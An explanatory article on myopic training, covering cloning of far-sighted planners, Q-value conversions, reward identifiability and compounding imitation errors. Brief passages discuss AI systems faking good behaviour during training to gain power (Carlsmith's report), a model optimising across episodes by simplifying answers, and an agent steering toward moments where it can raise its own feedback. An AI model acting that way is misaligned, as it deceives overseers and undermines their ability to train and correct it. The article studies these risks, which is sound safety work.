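# Training with one-step losses on targets that come from long-horizon planning

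## How losses, targets and policies can differ in horizon

A machine learning model can learn to act by copying an expert. In the simplest version, designers record the expert's action in each of many situations and train the model to choose the same actions. This training scores each action only on whether it matches the expert's action at that moment, and gives no credit for anything that happens later. But if the expert chose those actions by thinking ten moves ahead, a model that reproduces them well will act as if it had thought ahead too. Large language models get most of their early training this way, learning to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from text whose writers mostly knew how their sentences would continue.

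These differences matter to AI safety researchers because some of them have proposed short-sighted training as a safeguard. They hope that a model that never gets credit for distant results will not make dangerous long-term plans to achieve them. How well this would work depends a good deal on where the training targets come from.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the standard setting as a loop. At each time step, an agent observes a **state**, which describes its situation, and picks an **action**. One step later, it receives a **reward**, which is a single number, and enters a new state. Steps need not last a fixed amount of time, and the chapter's examples of actions range from setting the voltage of a robot's motor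 to deciding whether to have lunch. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). A **policy** assigns a probability to each action in each state.

Many tasks break up into episodes, such as single games of chess. The **return** is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and designers often shrink later rewards by a **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1:

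$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

A reward counts the same whenever it arrives if the discount factor γ is 1, while only the next reward counts if γ is 0. The **action value**, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. A learner can use it to credit a single choice with its long-term consequences.

The same chapter warns designers to reward what they want done, not the way to do it. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. An RL learner therefore has to work out how to reach the goal itself, while a learner that copies receives what somebody or something else has already worked out.

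**Behavior cloning** is the standard name for such copying, in which a policy is trained by supervised learning on an expert's recorded state and action pairs. It usually uses the **cross-entropy loss**, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The loss on an example is about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples.

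*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) sets the two styles of training side by side on one problem, where a model has to work through a chain of L intermediate states. The RL objective pays 1 if the model's final state is correct and 0 otherwise, so the model must run through the whole chain before it gets any signal. The supervised alternative is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} -\log \pi(y_k \mid y_{k-1}, \dots)$$

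where $y_{k-1}$ is the correct current state, $y_k$ is the correct next one, and the dots stand for the rest of the input. Each term concerns one step. The model also starts every step from the correct previous state and never from its own mistake, an arrangement that goes by the name of teacher forcing. This is a per-step loss: it scores each action or token separately against a target for that step, with no credit for later consequences.

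### Spend or save

Suppose an episode begins in a state with two possible actions. "Spend" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Save" gives no reward and leads to a second state, where the only action, "collect", gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode.

The action value of spending is 1 and that of saving is 0 + 3γ, so saving is better whenever γ is above one third. With γ = 0.9, saving has a value of 2.7, and an RL learner learns to save. If γ is 0, saving has a value of 0, so the learner learns to spend, and more training reinforces that choice.

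A planner with γ = 0.9 chooses to save in the first state and collect in the second, and a clone is trained on these choices with the cross-entropy loss. In the first state the loss is −log π(save), which falls as the probability of saving rises, so the clone learns to save and goes on to collect the reward of 3. That reward does not appear in the loss. If it were 3,000, the planner would make the same choices and the training run would be identical. If it were 0.5, its discounted value of 0.45 would be less than the 1 from spending, so the planner would spend and the clone would learn to spend. The reward affects the clone only through the planner's choice of labels, and all calculations about future rewards are finished before training begins.

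Scores can serve the same purpose as labels. Suppose an overseer who understands the game rates saving at 2.7 and spending at 1. A learner with γ = 0 that maximizes the rating of its next action will save. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety method on this arrangement. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with co-author David Lindner, summarizes it as short-sighted optimization against a human's sense of whether actions are generally good.

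### Three things that can be short-sighted

People use "myopic" to describe the loss, whatever produces the targets (the target process), and the trained policy. Each has its own horizon, meaning the number of future steps it takes into account.

The horizon of a loss depends on which later rewards count toward an action's score. In Farquhar and colleagues' formulation, ordinary RL looks for the policy that maximizes the current reward plus the expected discounted sum of all later ones. Their myopic version drops the later rewards, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. The forum essay *IID vs Myopia* describes the range between these two with a table of how much weight the ith reward should get in the nth decision. Under what it calls absolute myopia, only the decision's own reward counts, while under episodic myopia every reward in the same episode counts and none beyond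 it.

The end of an episode is also a horizon. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A learner that maximizes each episode's undiscounted return would press the button. The same learner would save in the spend-or-save game, because the delayed reward there arrives within the episode.

The target process in that game looked two steps ahead, which covered the whole game. Other targets involve no planning. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) uses "myopic" for models that learn to predict the next observation from the current one and an action, with a one-step loss on single-step targets. The target is whatever observation the environment produced next. To predict far ahead, users have to feed the model's outputs back into it repeatedly. The paper proposes a longer loss, in which the model receives the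 true starting observation and a sequence of K actions, and training scores its prediction of the endpoint K steps later. A planner's clone also has a one-step loss, but it can learn to save without a longer one because the planner already took the future into account when producing the label.

In the discussion under *IID vs Myopia*, one reader suggested that a safe objective would depend only on the model's output, not on the output's consequences. The essay's author worried that any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by scoring each output by its expected value under the original goal. The rating of 2.7 for saving is such a score. The reader agreed and narrowed the proposal to functions of the output that are not computed by way of its consequences. This is a condition on how the targets are produced, so nobody could check it by looking at the form of the loss.

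Policies can also differ in horizon, even when they behave the same way in training. Suppose two cloned policies both save. One has memorized "in the first state, save". The other has learned to read a sign that shows the payoff for collecting, and saves because 3 is more than 1. If the sign said 3 in every training example, both have a loss near zero, and the training data does not distinguish them. If the sign changes to 0.5, the memorizer still saves but the other clone spends. The memorizer has something like myopic cognition, an internal disregard for later consequences, even though it behaved just as prudently in training. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "myopia" only for this inner property, and says that myopic training might produce it but is not sufficient to do so. The post also says it is unclear exactly what the property is.

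A policy can also become more far-sighted than its loss in less deliberate ways. Farquhar and colleagues point to language models, which train on one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* imagines a stamp-collecting AI whose reward depends only on the stamps it collects on a given day, and lists reasons why it might come to value later days too. One reason is that "collect stamps" may be a simpler goal to learn than "collect stamps today". Another is meta-learning, where an outer training loop selects among many learners and can favor those that give up immediate reward for later gain. The post also lists objectives that depend on an estimate of future consequences, as targets from a planner do. There is little evidence for the more spontaneous routes. In the comments, one participant knew of no demonstration without meta-learning, and another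 recalled, while unsure of the details, a single case of a learner that sometimes cooperated with its past self.

In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training in order to gain power, Carlsmith says he thinks that long episodes and short episodes "aimed at inducing long-term optimization" both make goals that reach beyond the episode more likely. He bases this on argument rather than measurement. Like the spend-or-save example, his argument emphasizes what the training aims at rather than how long each scored unit lasts.

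A loss can also have a longer horizon than the optimal policy needs. For example, an RL learner might answer a long series of unrelated quiz questions and be rewarded for its undiscounted total score. The loss covers the whole series, but a policy that considers only the current question can be optimal.

Experimenters can also vary some of these horizons one at a time. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) studies policies that try to reach a given goal state. The experimenters varied how distant the goals were in training but kept the test task the same, and at test time an ideal planner gave each policy a series of optimal subgoals a fixed distance ahead. Longer training horizons changed the quality of the learned policy, though less so for policies trained by RL. Distance alone does not explain the loss in performance, because one way of sampling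 distant goals kept performance strong, while goals picked from unrelated parts of the data hurt every algorithm. A far-sighted planner at test time does not make up for what the policy failed to learn about nearby goals.

### Where the targets come from

Five kinds of target process can put foresight into a per-step loss.

- People who plan leave demonstrations and text behind, and a model can learn to reproduce them step by step.
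- A search algorithm tries out sequences of future moves in simulation, and the learner trains on the move that comes out best.
- Someone can gather many complete attempts at a task and train the learner on the ones that earned a high return, or label every attempt with its return and later ask for a high one.
- A model that has already learned long-term strategies through RL can act as teacher and supply its outputs to a student.
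- An overseer can rate each action by its predicted future usefulness.

Two further distinctions apply across this list. The first is whether the target depends on the learner. A **fixed target** does not change with the learner, so the planner's recorded "save" stays the same whatever the clone does. A **looped target** is recomputed each round using the learner's current model or behavior, which can let the learner surpass its first teacher. The second distinction is whose states the training covers. If an expert labels the states that the learner reaches, the data are on-policy, but the expert's answer in any given state is still a fixed target.

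An **outcome-dependent target** uses what happened after the action. Suppose a learner that picks at random plays the spend-or-save game 100 times, saving in about half of the games. Its designer keeps the games with a return above 2, which are the ones where it saved, and trains it on those with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The learner now saves more often, without a planner, because the training games were selected by their observed returns. This target is looped too, since a learner that never saved would produce no games with a return above 2.

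| Target process | Fixed or looped | Outcome-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | Fixed | No, unless someone filters them by result |
| Search | Fixed with a finished program; looped if the search runs on the learner's current model | No; it simulates consequences before the move |
| Attempts selected or labeled by return | Fixed with old recordings; looped with the learner's own attempts | Yes |
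| Teacher trained by RL | Fixed if the teacher no longer changes | No, unless someone keeps only the answers that proved right |
| Far-sighted overseer | Fixed if the overseer works alone; looped if the current learner helps with the rating | Depends on whether the overseer sees the result first |

The overseer's entry in the last column reflects a design choice. Farquhar and colleagues require that the rating not depend on directly observing the action's consequences. In the spend-or-save game, their overseer must approve of saving because it should lead to a payoff of 3, without waiting to see what the learner collects. If the learner could make the payoff look bigger than it was, an overseer who waited could reward that trick along with the saving.

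### Three definitions of myopic training

With this many things to attach to, the word "myopic" has caused trouble. One reader of *IID vs Myopia* complained of having no idea what its author meant by it, and the author replied that he had been using the term as a "focusing object" and thought any definition too hasty. A 2020 forum exchange among AI safety researchers turned up three definitions that conflict with one another:

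1. An RL procedure is myopic if its discount factor is zero.
2. An RL procedure is myopic if its discount factor is zero and, in the limit, it also encourages behavior in line with causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what the act causes. Such a learner should not cooperate with its past self in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because nothing it does now can change what its past self did.
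3. A machine learning procedure is myopic if the evaluation of the model goes on without a human looking at its output.

Existing algorithms can pass one test for myopia and fail another. GAIL and AIRL are imitation methods that use RL to bring a learner's behavior close to an expert's recorded trajectories. They pass the no-human test because no human judges the learner's output, but they fail the zero-discount test because their RL optimizes over many steps. Training with a human overseer who rates one action at a time passes the zero-discount test but fails the no-human test. One participant objected that the no-human test would count most deep RL as myopic, because a program usually computes the reward. He also thought that a zero discount already implies the causal-decision-theory condition if the agent is cleanly separate from its environment and each episode from the next. He was not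 sure that anyone could define the condition where those assumptions fail.

The planner's clone is an awkward case for the decision-theory test in particular. No human needs to look at its output, and its discount factor is zero if the reward at each step is how well it matches the planner. But an accurate clone will cooperate with its past self if the planner would, so the test measures the target process. Another participant in the exchange thought it misleading to call the imitation of a far-sighted system myopic.

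From here on, a method qualifies if it trains with a per-step loss. Cloning a planner qualifies, as does training on one rating per action or on the 50 or so games that the designer kept because they ended well. GAIL, AIRL and RL with a reward at the end of the chain do not. A method can qualify regardless of how far ahead the process that produced its targets looked, and regardless of whether the trained model has myopic cognition.

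## Imitating an optimal far-sighted policy compared with optimizing its objective

In the spend-or-save game, the planner's clone earned the same 3 as the planner, even though the reward never appeared in its training. The same thing happens in any environment if three premises hold:

1. The expert's policy is optimal for some reward, so no other policy has a higher expected return.
2. In every state that the student reaches, it gives each action the same probability as the expert would.
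3. The student acts in the environment where the expert acted, with the same starting states, the same consequences for each action and the same rewards.

The student then earns the optimal return. The student and the expert are equally likely to start in any given state and choose actions there with the same probabilities, so they are equally likely to reach any given second state. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so every sequence of states and actions is as likely for the student as for the expert, and their expected returns are equal.

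This argument uses the expert's optimality only in its last step. A student that copies a mediocre expert earns a mediocre return. The argument also applies to any other quantity that depends on states and actions. If the expert's way of saving uses a lot of electricity, the student's does too, whether or not anyone measures it.

### Converting rewards into one-step scores and back

A clone is trained only on the actions the expert chose, but a target process can also score every action. The 2020 forum exchange that produced the three definitions of myopic training began with an essay by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who doubted that short-sighted training makes systems safer. In his main argument, he converts a long-horizon reward into one-step scores, and then converts one-step scores back into a reward.

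The first conversion uses the optimal action value Q\*, which is the expected return from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

where s′ is the next state. Suppose an overseer knows Q\* and pays it to a student as an immediate reward. A student with a discount factor of zero simply picks the action with the highest score, and that action is optimal over the long run. In the spend-or-save game with γ = 1, Q\* is 1 for spending, 3 for saving and 3 for collecting. The student saves and then collects, as an RL learner with the original rewards would.

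Ngo inferred that the two kinds of training favor the same kinds of thinking. An ordinary RL agent benefits from planning a route to states with high rewards, and the same planning helps a one-step student work out which actions have high Q\* scores.

For the second conversion, suppose an overseer gives an approval score M(s, a) to every action in every state, by whatever method it likes. Define a reward

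$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives the equation for Q\* with M in place of Q\*. M is therefore the optimal action value for R, and a student that greedily follows M is also optimal for R over the long run. The scores 1, 3 and 3 recover the original rewards. Spending ends the episode, so nothing is subtracted and its reward is 1. Saving has a reward of 3 − 3 = 0, and collecting has a reward of 3.

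The scores don't have to come from a sensible plan. An overseer who gives 5 to spending, 2 to saving and 4 to collecting has in effect set rewards of 5, −2 and 4. Saving and then collecting earns a total of 2, so spending, which earns 5, is still best.

The second conversion also works for any discount factor, but the recovered reward depends on which one is used. A planner with γ = 0.9 scores the three actions at 1, 2.7 and 3. Converting these scores with γ = 0.9 gives rewards of 1, 0 and 3, while converting them with γ = 1 gives 1, −0.3 and 3. With γ = 0, the rewards equal the scores. Saving is optimal in all three cases, so the scores alone do not determine a horizon.

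This generality limits what can be concluded from the second conversion. One participant in the exchange objected that even a policy picked at random is optimal for some reward. He thought most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power, but most policies do not seek power. If so, the existence of an equivalent reward is little evidence about whether a given approval function is dangerous, and one has to examine how the overseer computes approval. He also pointed out that some approval functions have no equivalent reward if rewards may depend only on states or outcomes, not on the action itself.

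Two training setups with the same optimal policy can also differ in how hard they are to learn from. Ngo accepted that a student would learn faster from M directly than from the converted reward, because M has already assigned credit to each action and the RL learner would have to redo that. He also limited the equivalence to agents that cannot influence their own training. An RL agent that finds a way to raise its feedback at certain moments has a reason to steer toward those moments. A one-step student might learn to raise its feedback when it has the chance, without learning to seek out such chances.

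### The same conversion for sampled tokens

Ngo's student always takes the highest-scoring action, but language models usually sample. They turn each token's score q(s, a) into a probability proportional to exp q(s, a). Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, found a version of the conversion for this case. It replaces the maximum with a smooth stand-in, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

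$$r(s,a) = q(s,a) - V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \log \sum_{a'} \exp q(s',a')$$

A token that ends the text has no next state, so its reward equals its score. Blondel and colleagues prove that the map between rewards and scores is one-to-one, with exactly one table of scores for each table of rewards. In the spend-or-save game, the second state has only one action, so V there is 3 and the recovered rewards are again 1, 0 and 3.

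A student that samples from these scores saves with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. A procedure that lists complete episodes and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward would save with the same probability, since the episode "spend" has a total of 1 and "save, collect" has a total of 3. The one-step sampler matches this procedure without comparing whole episodes because the scores already account for later rewards. Computing the scores from the rewards requires working backwards from the end of every possible text.

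The proof assumes that the model can store any score for any context. It shows that predicting one token at a time does not by itself rule out planning, but a real network may be too small or too poorly trained to represent the scores that planning requires.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use related mathematics to prove that supervised fine-tuning of a language model on example responses with the cross-entropy loss is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring the reward an expert was pursuing. In their account, the fine-tuned model's log-probability for a token equals a reward plus the change in V from one state to the next. When summed over a whole text, these changes cancel except for a term that depends only on the prompt.

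They then tried using the hidden reward for RL. They fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 demonstrations and scored each token by how much its log-probability had risen since a checkpoint halfway through fine-tuning. RL on these scores, with the same prompts, consistently improved on the fine-tuned models across four instruction-following benchmarks. In one example, they changed a correct calculation of overtime pay to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit got a low score.

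These results suggest that a one-step loss can leave useful information about credit assignment in the model's probabilities, but they do not show that the model has the reward as a goal. Any policy that gives every token some probability, including one trained to imitate a careless writer, has an implicit reward in this sense. That reward would explain the demonstrations, but the writers may have wanted something else.

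### When the premises fail

An optimal expert visits only some of an environment's states. Suppose the first state has a third button, "wander", which leads to a corridor with an exit and a trapdoor. The expert never presses it, so the recordings have no labels for the corridor. A perfect clone never presses it either, but a clone that presses it by mistake once in a thousand games has not been trained on which way to turn. Training on the Q\* scores has an advantage here if the overseer supplies them for the corridor too. The next section covers how a clone's mistakes add up over long tasks.

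Changing the environment can hurt even a perfect clone, like the memorizer that went on saving after the payoff fell to 0.5. A student with the old Q\* scores makes the same mistake. A learner that continues RL under the new payoff will eventually switch to spending. This advantage comes from the continued training, because a policy trained by RL and then frozen will also keep saving unless it has learned to read the sign.

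When the expert is suboptimal, how much the student earns depends on what it copies. If saving always earns 3 and spending earns 1, an expert that saves in 80% of games averages 2.6. A clone that samples actions in the same proportions also averages 2.6, but one that always takes the expert's most common action earns 3. If the expert saves in only 40% of games, it averages 1.8, and the clone that takes the most common action always spends and earns 1. A student trained on this expert's action values saves and earns 3, because saving is still worth 3 and spending 1, however rarely the expert saves.

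When actions tie, an optimal expert can favor any of them. If the reward for collecting were 1, spending and saving would be equally good. A clone would copy whichever the expert preferred, while a student trained on Q\* could choose the other. Their returns would be the same until the reward changed slightly. Ties cause more trouble when the output is a number. If half of the expert's recordings steer left around a tree and half steer right, a student that minimizes squared error learns the average and drives into the tree.

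The expert may also know something that the student cannot see. Suppose the payoff for collecting is 3 in half of the games and 0.5 in the rest, and only the expert can tell which games are which. The expert saves when the payoff is 3 and spends when it is 0.5, for an average return of 2. The clone sees the expert save half the time, so it saves at random with the same frequency and earns 1.375 on average. An RL learner with the same information as the clone would learn to always save, which earns 1.75 on average. A student trained on the expert's Q\* scores would also always save, because the average score for saving is 1.75.

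Suppose the student could read the sign for a penalty of 0.1. If trained with RL, it could earn 1.9 by reading the sign first. The expert never reads the sign because it already has that information, so a student trained to imitate the expert never learns to read it either. In this game, imitating an optimal expert is worse than optimizing the expert's objective, even with unlimited data and no training error.

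### The disagreement between Demski and Hubinger

Abram Demski concluded in the 2020 exchange that one-step imitation of Q-learning, an RL method that estimates Q\* from experience, does not differ significantly from Q-learning itself. He objected to calling such imitation myopic. He wanted a definition of myopic training under which small errors in the loss would be unlikely to cause huge errors in outcomes, but said he was not sure how to get one.

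Evan Hubinger agreed with him that one-step RL on Q\* scores and ordinary Q-learning are equivalent as training setups, but said the trained models could still differ internally. One model might work out at each step what the expert would do and then do it, while another might pursue the expert's goal directly. If the expert has an odd habit, only the first model will copy it.

Suppose the expert always taps the table twice before collecting, and tapping has no effect on the return. An optimizer has no reason to tap, but the per-step loss penalizes it for leaving the taps out, so training favors either the imitator or an optimizer that has memorized the habit. Quirks in the demonstrations therefore select for imitation to some extent. If the expert is exactly optimal and never faces a tie, it has no quirks, and the imitator and the optimizer get the same loss.

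Hubinger wanted to train models to imitate HCH, an imagined human who answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. He worried that a model might instead optimize for low loss over many episodes. It might then give simpler answers than HCH would, to make its later work easier. According to a post Hubinger co-wrote on open problems with myopia, an imitator with a discount factor of zero would never do this.

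Ngo asked what feature of myopic training would select for a model that thinks about how HCH would pursue a goal, rather than one that just pursues the goal. He was not sure the two were different. Rohin Shah, another participant, suggested that this might be the crux. As he understood it, he, Demski and Ngo all thought that myopic cognition would have benefits, but doubted that myopic training was likely to produce it. The participants argued from principle, and none cited an experiment that could settle the question.

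Demski and Hubinger can both be right, because they compared different things. Two systems can behave alike on the training distribution, which is all that the loss measures, but differently under an intervention, such as a new payoff or an unfamiliar starting state. Even if they behave alike under every intervention on the task, they might have different aims. An imitator with a perfect model of an optimal expert would save, spend and replan exactly as an optimizer would. But if it learned that the expert had adopted a new goal, it would change its behavior to match, and the optimizer would not.

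### Why behavior does not reveal the reward

Researchers have studied a closely related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, for decades. It involves inferring an agent's reward from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a large set of rewards typically makes the same observed policy optimal. They suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as much as possible from worse ones. This heuristic is sensible, but it isn't guaranteed to find the agent's actual reward.

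*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of the ambiguity. A constant reward makes every behavior optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behavior is best. Two rewards that differ by more than scale can also share an optimal policy. In the spend-or-save game, a payoff of 3,000 left the planner's choices unchanged.

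An agent that chooses with some randomness gives away more. If its choices follow the exponential rule from the language-model case, then the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two action values. Saving with probability 0.88 implies that saving is worth 2 more than spending, which rules out a payoff of 3,000. But even this much information does not fix the reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the classic result. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

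$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

The policy stays the same. Conversely, if two rewards give the same policy in the same environment with the same discount factor, they must differ by a term of this form.

In the spend-or-save game with γ = 1, let Φ be −3 in the second state and 0 everywhere else. The reward for saving changes from 0 to 3, the reward for collecting changes from 3 to 0, and the reward for spending stays at 1. An agent with the original rewards saves because of what it will collect later, while an agent with the new rewards saves because saving is rewarded immediately. The second agent needs no foresight and would make the same choices with a discount factor of zero. Nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them play this game. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes separating immediate rewards from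 future ones as the fundamental challenge of the field.

This matters for students trained with per-step losses, because even a perfect match with a far-sighted expert doesn't show whether the student wants the distant outcome or just "wants" to take the actions that lead there. Ngo's conversions also rely on the fact that different objectives can produce the same policy, since they move value between the immediate score and the future without changing the policy.

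More sophisticated imitation methods do not avoid this. AIRL, the adversarial method from the previous section, is designed to learn a reward and a state function like Φ separately. Kang shows that in an environment without randomness, even completely successful training identifies only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which a perfect clone already contains. Separating out the reward requires further conditions, including a reward that depends only on the state.

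Other information can narrow down the reward. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang notes that in a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the cost of a new engine provided this known reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that observing the optimal policy under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. In the example above, if γ were lowered to 0.1, saving would be worth only 0.3 to the agent that saves for the payoff, so it would switch to spending, while the agent that likes saving would keep saving. Disconnecting the collect button would also distinguish the two agents.

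*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a similar result for an agent that faces many tasks. No single task identifies the agent's reward, but two rewards that produce the same optimal behavior in every possible task can differ only by a constant. Experimenters usually cannot set a trained model's discount rate, so testing the model in new environments is more practical.

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent's behavior relates to its reward, for instance that it is optimal or follows the exponential rule. Human experts fit neither description exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard assumption before an observer draws wrong conclusions about the reward. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a result that if the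 observer assumes nothing about how a person makes decisions, any reward could explain the person's behavior. For example, someone who always spends might love spending, or might want to save but repeatedly make the wrong choice.

### Same behavior, different choices under intervention

Knowing the objective does not settle everything either, because two agents can pursue the same goal with different beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. An outside observer knows that the AI wants to maximize a good outcome, and that it correctly understands what each treatment does in ordinary patients. The numbers, which follow from their example, are these:

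| Share of all patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure marker on, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Marker on, bad outcome | 20% | 0% |
| Marker off, good outcome | 20% | 20% |
| Marker off, bad outcome | 40% | 40% |

Now suppose that all patients start taking a second drug that forces the marker on. The observer has no data on how the 60% of patients whose marker used to be off will respond. The AI might believe that these patients will all do badly on treatment 1 and well on treatment 0. It would then expect good outcomes for 40% of all patients on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0, and choose treatment 0. With different beliefs, it would expect 80% on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0, and choose treatment 1. Both sets of beliefs fit the table exactly.

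Behavior still provides some information. Before seeing any data, an observer knows only that the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between −1 and 1. The table narrows this to between −0.4 and 0.8, which is not enough to rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for ruling out a decision. This condition is easier to meet when the situation that the intervention forces was already common in the data. If the marker had been on in nearly all patients, treatment 1's better record would have been enough to predict the AI's choice.

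When a student copies a far-sighted expert, a long record of the two making identical choices supports predictions mainly about situations like the recorded ones. The student can share the expert's objective and still choose differently from the expert after an intervention, because the demonstrations did not show what the expert believed about cases that never came up.

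## How imitation errors grow over long tasks

Real clones make mistakes, and a long plan gives them many chances to. Suppose the spend-or-save game required 100 saves in a row to collect the 3, and any slip left the player with nothing. A clone that picks the expert's action 99% of the time would get through all 100 steps in about 37% of games (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). It would earn 1.10 on average, barely more than the 1 it could have had by spending at the start. At 98% accuracy it would earn 0.40 on average, so an imperfect copy of a far-sighted plan can do worse than a short-sighted policy.

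### Summed step losses and whole trajectories

A **trajectory** is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. By the chain rule of probability, the probability that a policy π produces a particular trajectory of T steps is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The factors written with P describe the environment and are the same for every policy. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

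$$-\log P_\pi(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + \text{constant}$$

The sum on the right is the total cross-entropy loss over the episode. Minimizing it over a set of recordings therefore selects the policy that makes the complete recorded trajectories most likely. Language models are an especially simple case, because adding a given token to a given text always leads to the same next state. If a model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11. They add up to 1.02, which is minus the logarithm of 0.36, the probability of the whole reply.

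A loss made of one-step terms can fit a distribution over long plans. Suppose half of a group of travelers buy a ferry ticket in the morning and board the ferry at night, while the other half do the same with a train. A model trained to imitate them one step at a time learns to buy each ticket half of the time and to board whichever one it has a ticket for. Its full days then follow the same distribution as the travelers', although no term in the loss compares the morning's action with the evening's.

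The terms are still one-step in another respect, because training computes them only in states the expert reached. This leaves the same gap as in the game with the "wander" button, where the recordings had no labels for the corridor.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this gap leads to compounding errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result for a task where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the student disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, then over T steps

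$$\text{student's cost} \le \text{expert's cost} + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of T arises because longer tasks produce more disagreements, about Tε on average. The other arises because a single disagreement can spoil all the steps that follow.

Suppose a student is following a cliff road with no way back up, and every step after a fall adds a penalty of 1. If the student errs once in 10,000 steps, its average penalty is about 0.5 over 100 steps and about 48 over 1,000 steps, so making the task ten times as long makes the penalty nearly a hundred times as large. A classifier with the same error rate would make 0.1 mistakes on average when sorting 1,000 unrelated photographs.

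Errors can also compound when the student can recover from them. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a student predicts each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, with an error rate of ε. When the student has to use its own previous output instead, the example's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps if ε is 1%. The formula fits a process in which one error makes every later output wrong until another error happens to cancel it.

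These are worst cases. A driver who drifts slightly to the left can usually steer back, and the mistake then does little harm. Ross and colleagues capture this with a number u, the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. But a clone has to recover on its own, and it may never have seen how. A far-sighted expert can make this worse because it avoids trouble well in advance, so its recordings contain few examples of getting out of trouble.

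### Asking the expert about the student's states

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is Ross and colleagues' method for collecting those missing examples. The first round is ordinary behavior cloning. In the second round the student acts, and for every state the student reaches, the expert provides the action it would have taken there. DAgger adds these labeled states to the earlier data and trains a new student on everything. It repeats this process for several rounds and keeps the student that does best on validation data.

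Training still uses a per-step loss on fixed targets, and only the choice of states has changed. The extra cost is now at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the best available policy's error rate on the states collected over all rounds. With 1,000 steps, an ε of one in 10,000 and a u of 3, the part that grows with task length is 0.3, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound. On the cliff road, u is about as large as T, so the new bound is also roughly quadratic in T.

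Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human supplied the correct steering. Students trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, DAgger produced a student that never fell off.

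In their second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner that had full access to the game's internal state and simulated the exact consequences of future actions. The student was much simpler, with one linear classifier for each of four buttons and features of the last few images and actions as input. After ordinary cloning, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped from a good distance away and its recordings did not show what to do right next to one. DAgger students also ran into obstacles in early rounds, but the planner then labeled those situations with the actions it would take, and the students learned to get free. The best of them covered about 3,000 units per stage, out of an average stage length of a little over 4,200.

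These students learned a planner's long-range competence through a one-step loss, but they needed the planner to be available during training. Meeting that requirement is easy with a program but becomes expensive when the expert is a person. When the expert is a language model, on-policy distillation applies the same idea to text that the student writes.

### A bound that does not grow with length

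For many years the quadratic bound suggested that plain cloning was a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a more favorable conclusion by using the chain-rule identity and measuring error over whole trajectories. Their measure is the squared **Hellinger distance** between the expert's distribution P and the student's distribution Q:

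$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

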